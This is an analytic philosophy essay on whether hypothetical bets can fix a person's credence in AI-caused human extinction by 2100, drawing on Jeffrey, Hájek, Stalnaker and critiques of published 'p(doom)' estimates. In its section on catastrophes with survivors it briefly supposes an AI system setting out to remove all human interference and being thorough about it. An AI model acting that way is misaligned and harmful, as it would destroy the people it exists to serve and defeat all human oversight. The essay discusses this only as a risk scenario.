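Rabinowicz and Eriksson name the philosopher Richard Jeffrey as one of those who held that betting rates only measure credence. On this view, the biconditional becomes a claim about when an instrument is reliable:

> In suitable conditions, a person's betting rate for A is a good measure of P(A).

The puritan's lack of a betting rate is no longer a counterexample. Jeffrey compared betting to a thermometer, which is reliable only within a certain range of temperatures. A thermometer that would burst in an oven can still be used to check a child for fever.

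Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that betting has no such range, because an offer could in principle carry information about any proposition whatever.

This shows only that we should not describe the range as a list of propositions. A thermometer in direct sunlight reads too high in any weather, so we hang it in the shade. The corresponding remedy for bets on a horse race is to have a machine that Ada trusts choose the bets at random.

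On the measurement view, we can also correct Ada's betting odds, just as we recovered her opinion of the horse from her price. Suppose she would bet on E with an outside bookie at odds of 1 to 30, a rate of about 0.03. If we know that she thinks such a bookie is 10/3 times as likely to exist if humanity survives as if it doesn't, we can multiply her odds by 10/3. This gives odds of 1 to 9, or a credence of 0.10.

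For E, though, our estimate of Ada's credence would depend mostly on the corrections. We would need to know what she believes about visitors from space, how far she trusts them to pay, and what she thinks money would be worth without people. A small mistake about any of these could make the estimate badly wrong. Even without this problem, the measurement view explains only how to find Ada's credence, not what a credence is.

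### Which comes first

Rabinowicz and Eriksson object to all hypothetical constructions of this kind. With enough ingenuity, they say, we might construct a bet whose rate always equals the person's credence. But we would be relying on our independent understanding of credence to guide the construction, so the construction would not explain credence. In Ada's example, we knew that a supposition needed adjusting when it gave 0.03 or 0.53 because we had stipulated that her credence in E is 0.10. Without the stipulation, we would have had no reason to prefer a bookie who teaches her nothing to one who teaches her something.

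A related objection to the view that decision theory concerns idealised agents and not real people is that nobody can observe an idealised agent's bets, so it is unclear why her credences should have anything special to do with betting.

One answer, which Schlosser gives for dispositions, is that an account can be informative without defining its subject in other terms. We learn something from Lewis's analysis about how a glass's structure and a blow combine to break it, even if nobody can define fragility without circularity. The corresponding account of credence would be that a person's credence in A is the rate at which she would bet if her credence stayed the same, betting did not affect A, the prize was worth the same to her whether or not A was true, and she cared about nothing else. Although this account mentions credence on both sides, it implies that someone with a credence of 0.80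 in rain would, in those conditions, refuse to sell a £1 bet for 50p. It also shows how credence combines with desire to produce a choice, and it gives numbers such as 0.80 a meaning that "fairly confident" lacks.

We can still learn from the bets even though we use a prior understanding of credence to choose the conditions. People could tell hot from cold before there were thermometers, and they used that ability to judge which thermometers worked. The thermometers then let them detect differences they could not feel. Bets on rain can refine our ordinary notion of confidence in a similar way, because we can compare what people pay with what they say and whether they take an umbrella.

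The objection therefore shows that the circular account fails as a definition, but not that it is useless as an explanation. A credence can't be defined as a hypothetical betting rate if we have to mention the credence to specify the right bet. Critics of the betting interpretation therefore start elsewhere. Rabinowicz and Eriksson favour a functional account, on which credences are inner states that track the truth and guide behaviour, while others treat credence as a basic notion that needs no definition. Someone who already understands credence can still use the circular account to explain what a credence of 0.10 in E amounts to. But the account can't settle a disagreement between someone who thinks Ada's credence is 0.10 and someone who thinks it is 0.03, because each will imagine her betting with that credence held fixed and find that she bets at the rate he expected.

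## Whether hypothetical odds fix a credence in AI catastrophe

Ada's credence in E, the proposition that AI causes human extinction by 2100, is 0.10 because we stipulated it. We have to infer real people's credences from what they say and do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and said the odds of human extinction within the next decade were over 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported this alongside older estimates. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent.

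On the hypothetical-bet analysis, Hubinger's credence is over 0.10 if and only if he would bet on extinction at a rate above 0.10 if he could bet on it and be paid. His statement therefore has determinate content only if something settles at least roughly what that rate would be, and there is a simple argument that nothing does.

### The argument for indeterminacy

Suppose we don't know Ada's credence in E, but we do know how she would bet in any situation we care to describe. The argument runs:

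1. Ada's credence in E is q if and only if her betting rate would be q if she could bet on E and be paid.
2. Several ways in which she could bet on E and be paid are equally close to the actual world.
3. Her betting rate is not the same in all of them.
4. So there is no number q such that her betting rate would be q if she could bet on E and be paid.

If all this is right, the analysis does not select any number as her credence.

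The third premise is easy to accept, given how much Ada's rate depends on the bookie. Say that three kinds are equally close: a visitor whose people survived advanced AI, with whom she would bet at 0.03, a machine that outlived its makers, with which she would bet at 0.27, and a device that tells her nothing about E, with which she would bet at 0.10. (These numbers are invented, like all of Ada's.)

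The second premise is more open to dispute, because an automated elephant reserve seems much closer to actuality than an afterlife in which bookmakers pay their debts. But the premise requires only some variety among the closest ways of being paid, not that every way be equally close. Hájek's example of a fragile glass shows how easily such variety can arise. The glass has one strong spot, covering perhaps a tenth of its surface. It would survive a blow there but shatter if struck anywhere else. Hájek denies that the glass would break if someone struck it, because they might hit the strong spot, and a world in which they do need not be more remote than one in which they hit somewhere else. He calls the glass's disposition "minkish", with the "mi" taken from "might", because the glass is disposed to break when struck but might not.

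Unlike the sorcerer's glass, this example involves no magic. "If someone struck it" leaves open where the blow would land. Similarly, "if Ada could bet on E and be paid" leaves open who would pay her and what he would be like. Even if the bookies in the closest possible worlds all came from the same planet, some might be cheerful about AI and others gloomy, and neither temperament seems further from the way things actually are.

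Saying that Ada's rate would *probably* be 0.10 doesn't help. Hájek considers the same amendment for the glass. It isn't true that the glass would probably break if struck, because its chance of breaking would be close to zero if the blow landed on the strong spot, even though it would be close to one anywhere else. Averaging Ada's three rates with equal weights gives about 0.13, but nothing in the analysis justifies equal weights. Weighting them by how likely Ada thinks each bookie is would give only her credence in E on the supposition that some such bookie exists.

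### Conditional excluded middle

Stalnaker, who did not allow ties for the closest world, would reject the argument. He accepted conditional excluded middle, the principle that either C would be true if A were true, or C would be false if A were true. Lewis denied it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives an example that Lewis borrowed from Quine, in which the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi are compatriots. A world in which both are Italian seems no closer than one in which both are French. Lewis concluded that it is false that Bizet would have been Italian if the two had been compatriots, and also false that he would not have been.

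Suppose Ada always prices a £1 bet in whole pence. Her rate would then be one of the 101 numbers 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Given conditional excluded middle, there is a particular number among these that would be her rate if she were asked to price the bet.

The way people talk is good evidence for the principle. Suppose a fair coin is never tossed. Most people say there is a 50 per cent chance it would have landed heads if tossed, and a 50 per cent chance it would have landed tails. The two claims can't both be true, so their probabilities add up to certainty that one of them is. On Lewis's view both are false, which makes it hard to see why anyone should give either a probability of a half. In *Talking About Worlds*, Mandelkern (2018) uses judgements of this kind to defend the principle. He also uses them to reject the assumption, in Hájek's argument from what might happen to the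 glass, that "it would" and "it might not" contradict each other.

Quantifiers provide more evidence. "No student would have passed if they had goofed off" seems to mean the same as "Every student would have failed if they had goofed off", as we would expect if each student either would have passed or would have failed. But Todd, Rabern and Schwarz point out in *Illusions of Commutativity* that many other expressions give the same impression. "No student thinks they passed" sounds equivalent to "Every student thinks they failed", although a student can have no opinion. So they doubt that we should infer a principle of logic from how such sentences sound.

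Opponents of conditional excluded middle mainly worry about what would make the conditionals true. Suppose there are a hundred identical fair coins, each governed by chance, that nobody ever tosses. If the principle holds, there seems to be a fact about how each coin would have landed, presumably heads for some and tails for others, though nothing about the coins or their surroundings explains the difference. Philosophers call such facts primitive counterfacts. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* defends the principle and accepts the consequence that physicalism, roughly the view that the physical facts fix all the others, is false.

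Even someone who accepts primitive counterfactual facts about coins should hesitate to let such facts fix credences. Imagine a hundred duplicates of Ada on a hundred duplicate Earths. If nothing else settles which bookie each of them would have met, some would presumably have bet at 0.03 and others at 0.27. According to the analysis, they would disagree about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, despite having the same brains, evidence and plans. None of them could find out her own credence either, because none could find out which bookie she would have met.

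### What every supposition agrees on

Stalnaker thought that the notion of similarity between worlds is vague, so no hidden fact settles which nationality Bizet and Verdi would have shared if they had been compatriots. If we make the notion precise in one way, Bizet would have been Italian, and if we make it precise in another, Verdi would have been French. A conditional is determinately true exactly when it is true however we make the notion precise. This also answers the worry that two bookies will hardly ever be *exactly* equally close, because they can count as tied if nothing settles which is closer.

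On this view, Ada has exactly one credence in E however we make closeness precise, so we can truly say that she has one. Oddly, though, we can't truly say of any number that it is her credence. Todd and colleagues object to this way of avoiding primitive counterfacts. They argue that if either "heads" or "tails" is the right answer about an untossed coin, ordinary logic leads us to expect that something makes it right, and that a defender who denies this has to find a fault in reasoning that looks harmless.

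Ada can still have some determinate opinions where the suppositions agree. Her rate is between 0.03 and 0.27 with all three bookies, so she determinately thinks E less likely than a fair coin landing heads. It is indeterminate whether she thinks E less likely than three heads in a row, which has a probability of 0.125. Since humanity can't die out by 2050 without having died out by 2100, no bookie could reverse her ranking of those two propositions.

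Comparisons between people can also be determinate. Suppose Bea would bet at 0.17, 0.40 and 0.69 with the same three bookies. Her range overlaps with Ada's, but she gives E a higher probability than Ada does with each bookie. Her odds are always about six times Ada's, because both women draw the same lesson from each bookie and so multiply their odds by the same factor. We could then say that Bea is more worried than Ada, and by how much, without being able to say how worried either of them is. Similarly, we can know that one hill is 60 metres taller than another without knowing the height of either.

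Much of this depends on Ada and Bea interpreting the bookies in the same way. Bea might think that a machine that honours its bets after outliving its makers proves that machines can be trusted. If she would therefore bet with it at 0.17, while Ada would still bet at 0.27, it would be indeterminate which of them was more worried.

It also depends on which suppositions we admit. If a pound might be worth ten times as much to Ada after extinction, even the device that gives her no information would lead her to bet at 0.53, and she would no longer determinately think E less likely than heads. If we admit enough bookies and prizes, almost any rate between 0 and 1 becomes possible. We could shrink the range by excluding every supposition that distorts Ada's rate, but we would already need to know her credence to do that.

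### Choosing a bookie by convention

Perhaps we should choose one bookmaker by convention, as people once chose a standard kilogram and a zero for the temperature scale. Nobody thinks weights and temperatures are unreal because of those choices. If everyone agreed that "a credence of 0.10 in human extinction" means a willingness to bet at 0.10 with one particular, carefully described machine, the phrase would have a definite meaning.

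A change of bookie can reverse which of two people is more worried, as the example of Ada and Bea shows. The choice of bookie therefore affects more than the scale on which we express their opinions, unlike a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which changes the numbers but not which of two days is warmer.

Credences also have work to do that no convention can alter. Suppose Ada has savings that she means to leave to her grandchildren. If she spends the money now, she will be 100 units of utility better off if E is true, since it would otherwise go to waste, and 20 units worse off if E is false. With a credence of 0.10 she should keep it, because

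> (0.10 × 100) − (0.90 × 20) = −8.

With a credence of 0.27, Ada should spend her savings, because the same calculation gives about +12. Agreeing to use the machine that outlived its makers as our standard bookie will not make her spend them. If she keeps them, and would keep them as long as spending them had a negative expected value by her own estimate, we have some reason to think our convention misdescribes her.

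Nobody has adopted such a convention. Adopting one might give a meaning to estimates people make later, but it can't explain what Hubinger meant in September 2026.

### Whether rain is any better

A defender of the analysis may reply that the argument proves too much, because a bet on rain is underspecified too. The condition "if Ada could bet on rain and be paid" leaves open whether the bookmaker is her brother-in-law or a meteorologist, and Rabinowicz and Eriksson would add that bets on any other proposition are underspecified in the same way. If leaving the bookmaker unspecified made a credence indeterminate, hardly anyone would have a determinate credence in anything.

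The reply is correct that the difference is one of degree, but it is a large difference. Suppose Ada's credence in rain is 0.80, which gives odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the bookmakers she might ordinarily use would shift those odds by no more than a tenth in either direction, and that a pound is worth the same to her in wet weather as in dry, to within 5 per cent. For E, let the bookmakers multiply her odds by anything from 0.3 to 10/3, as the visitor and the machine do, and let a pound after extinction be worth between a tenth and ten times its usual value.

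| | Rain | E |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulated credence | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Betting rates with different bookies | 0.78 to 0.81 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Betting rates when the prize's value varies as well | 0.77 to 0.82 | 0.003 to 0.79 |

The longest and shortest odds differ by a factor of about 1.4 for rain and more than a thousand for E. So "Ada's credence in rain is about 0.80" is true on every ordinary supposition, and it hardly matters that the third decimal place is undetermined. For E, very little is true on every ordinary supposition except that she isn't certain either way.

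These figures exclude bookmakers with inside knowledge. A defender might call this unfair, since meteorologists are much more common than visitors from space. But we know what an undistorted bet on rain would be like, because people can bet with friends who know no more about the weather than they do, and there is no ordinary bet on E to compare with the strange ones.

### Vague predictions and unsupported ones

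People who distrust published figures for AI catastrophe usually have other objections, and some complain that nobody has said what the figures are probabilities of. Insiders speak of "p(doom)", their probability of doom, and Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. In November 2026 Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* attributed its figure to the researcher Nikola Jurkovic, and a "risk to humanity" could be anything from a collapse of public services to the death of everyone. Reports differ even on Hubinger's view. Axios gave his odds of extinction, but the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* can be read as giving the odds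 that AI will become *able* to kill everyone, which ought to be higher than the odds that it does.

This vagueness can occur without indeterminate betting rates, and vice versa. "AI has gone really badly by 2035" is vague, but people could bet on it if they appointed a judge and expected to survive. E is fairly precise, and specifying further what counts as AI causing an extinction would not make a bet on E any easier to collect.

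A speaker may also be deliberately imprecise. "Over 10 per cent" sets a lower limit, and Axios suggests that people inside a laboratory can use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. It would be a mistake to ask whether someone who uses the number this way really means 0.10 or 0.12.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different complaint, that the figures have no support. They argue that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to the frequency of similar events, to a reliable theory, or to her own judgement. Insurers can count car accidents, but no past event is enough like extinction by AI. Nor do forecasters have a theory of it comparable to the physics they use to predict asteroid impacts. That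 leaves only judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median among people with a strong record of forecasting other events was 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on other events is weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones. A forecaster might know the true probability of every event but never announce a figure below 1 per cent. Under one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse than a rival without this habit.

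Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that forecasters have the opinions they report. They say that you can take or leave somebody's odds on the Kentucky Derby without hearing her reasons, but that a government which acts on a probability owes the public an explanation. A gambler who feels 90 per cent sure that the next spin will come up red has a definite credence with nothing to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts on record. But a bet on extinction by asteroid is as hard to collect on as a bet on E. Better evidence about AI would make the published figures more credible, but it wouldn't make a bet on E any easier to collect on.

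### Catastrophes with survivors

Most disasters leave survivors who can settle bets. Let D be the proposition that AI kills at least a billion people by 2100 but leaves survivors. Ada could bet on D with an ordinary bookmaker, and her heirs could collect if she died. The bookmaker might also be dead, his bank might have failed, and a pound might buy much more or much less than before. But we have some idea from wars and epidemics of how disasters affect debts and prices, so we can estimate these effects. The range of possible betting rates should therefore be wider for D than for rain, but much narrower than for E. On the hypothetical-bet analysis, a prediction that AI will go "really, really badly" could have fairly determinate content insofar as it concerns disasters like D.

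Can we work out Ada's credence in extinction from bets like these? Suppose she has a credence of 0.10 in E, 0.20 in D and 0.70 in neither. She pays for her bets in advance, and a pound is worth as much to her after D as if neither happened. If losing a pound would also matter as much to her after extinction, her fair price is £20 for a £100 bet on D and £70 for a £100 bet on neither. One of these bets will pay her £100 if anyone survives, but together they are worth only £90 to her, and the missing £10 corresponds to her credence in E.

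However, the calculation assumes that she would mind being a pound poorer once everyone was dead. If money would then mean nothing to her, only the possibilities with survivors count, and her rate for D is

> 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 0.22.

Ada's rate for neither is about 0.78, so her two rates add up to 1. Suppose a second woman has credences of 0.55 in E, 0.10 in D and 0.35 in neither, and also thinks money would be worthless after extinction. Her rates for D and neither are 0.10/0.45 and 0.35/0.45, or about 0.22 and 0.78, the same as Ada's. The two women agree on every bet that a survivor could collect, even though the second woman thinks humanity will probably die out and Ada thinks it probably won't.

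If we instead asked Ada about disasters that kill a million people, a hundred million and a billion, the trend in her answers might not extend to a disaster that kills everyone. A criminal who used AI to design a virus might kill billions and still miss some remote islands, whereas an AI system that set out to remove all human interference would have a reason to be thorough, so Ada's opinion of the first danger is a poor guide to her opinion of the second.

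Or we could ask how likely she thinks it is that everyone would die, given that at least a billion people did. Her answer should be 0.10/0.30, or one in three, and multiplying that by her credence of 0.30 in a disaster of that size gives 0.10. But on the betting analysis, this conditional credence is her rate for a bet on E that is called off unless at least a billion people die, and if she won that bet, nobody would be left to pay her.

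The 2022 tournament tried another kind of payable bet, one that can be settled within months, by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. But someone who thinks extinction much more likely than her colleagues do will earn more by reporting what she expects them to say, unless she expects them to adopt her view. The method's defenders argue that it encourages honest answers if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does so for extinction by AI, because little evidence on that question could change anyone's mind.

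### What the argument takes for granted

The first premise of the argument for indeterminacy is the hypothetical-bet analysis. If the analysis is false, Ada can have a single credence without a single hypothetical betting rate.

Hájek's glass example is a problem for anyone who overlooks this. It supports the premise that the closest suppositions can differ, but Hájek says that the glass is plainly fragile, not that its fragility is indeterminate. He concludes that we should reject the analysis of fragility in terms of what would happen if someone struck the glass. He also has a version of the argument that works even on Stalnaker's view. Suppose someone strikes the glass, happens to hit the strong spot, and leaves it whole. It is then false that the glass would break if someone struck it, because someone did and it didn't break, but the glass was still fragile.

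We can say something similar about credence. Suppose Ada reads that the chance of extinction by asteroid this century is one in a million (another invented number), trusts the source and adopts the figure. She thinks this extinction is exactly as likely as a given ticket winning a fair lottery with a million tickets. Her credence seems fully determinate. But bookies from another planet might be able to deflect asteroids or aim them, so her betting rate would vary with the bookie here too. If the argument about E were sound, a parallel argument would show that she has no determinate credence in extinction by asteroid. It is more plausible that she has one and that the analysis can't account for it.

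A defender of the hypothetical-bet analysis might answer that the asteroid is a special case, because Ada has a published figure to rely on and a lottery ticket to compare it with. But then her evidence and comparisons give her credence its content, and the hypothetical bets add nothing to it.

Hubinger's credence in extinction may still be indeterminate for another reason. He committed himself only to "over 10 per cent", and he might have no settled view on whether 12 or 30 per cent would be more accurate. He might hesitate when asked to compare the likelihood of extinction with that of drawing a numbered ticket, or give different answers on different days. His opinion would then be imprecise because of how he thinks about AI, and equally imprecise whatever the nearest outside bookie was like.
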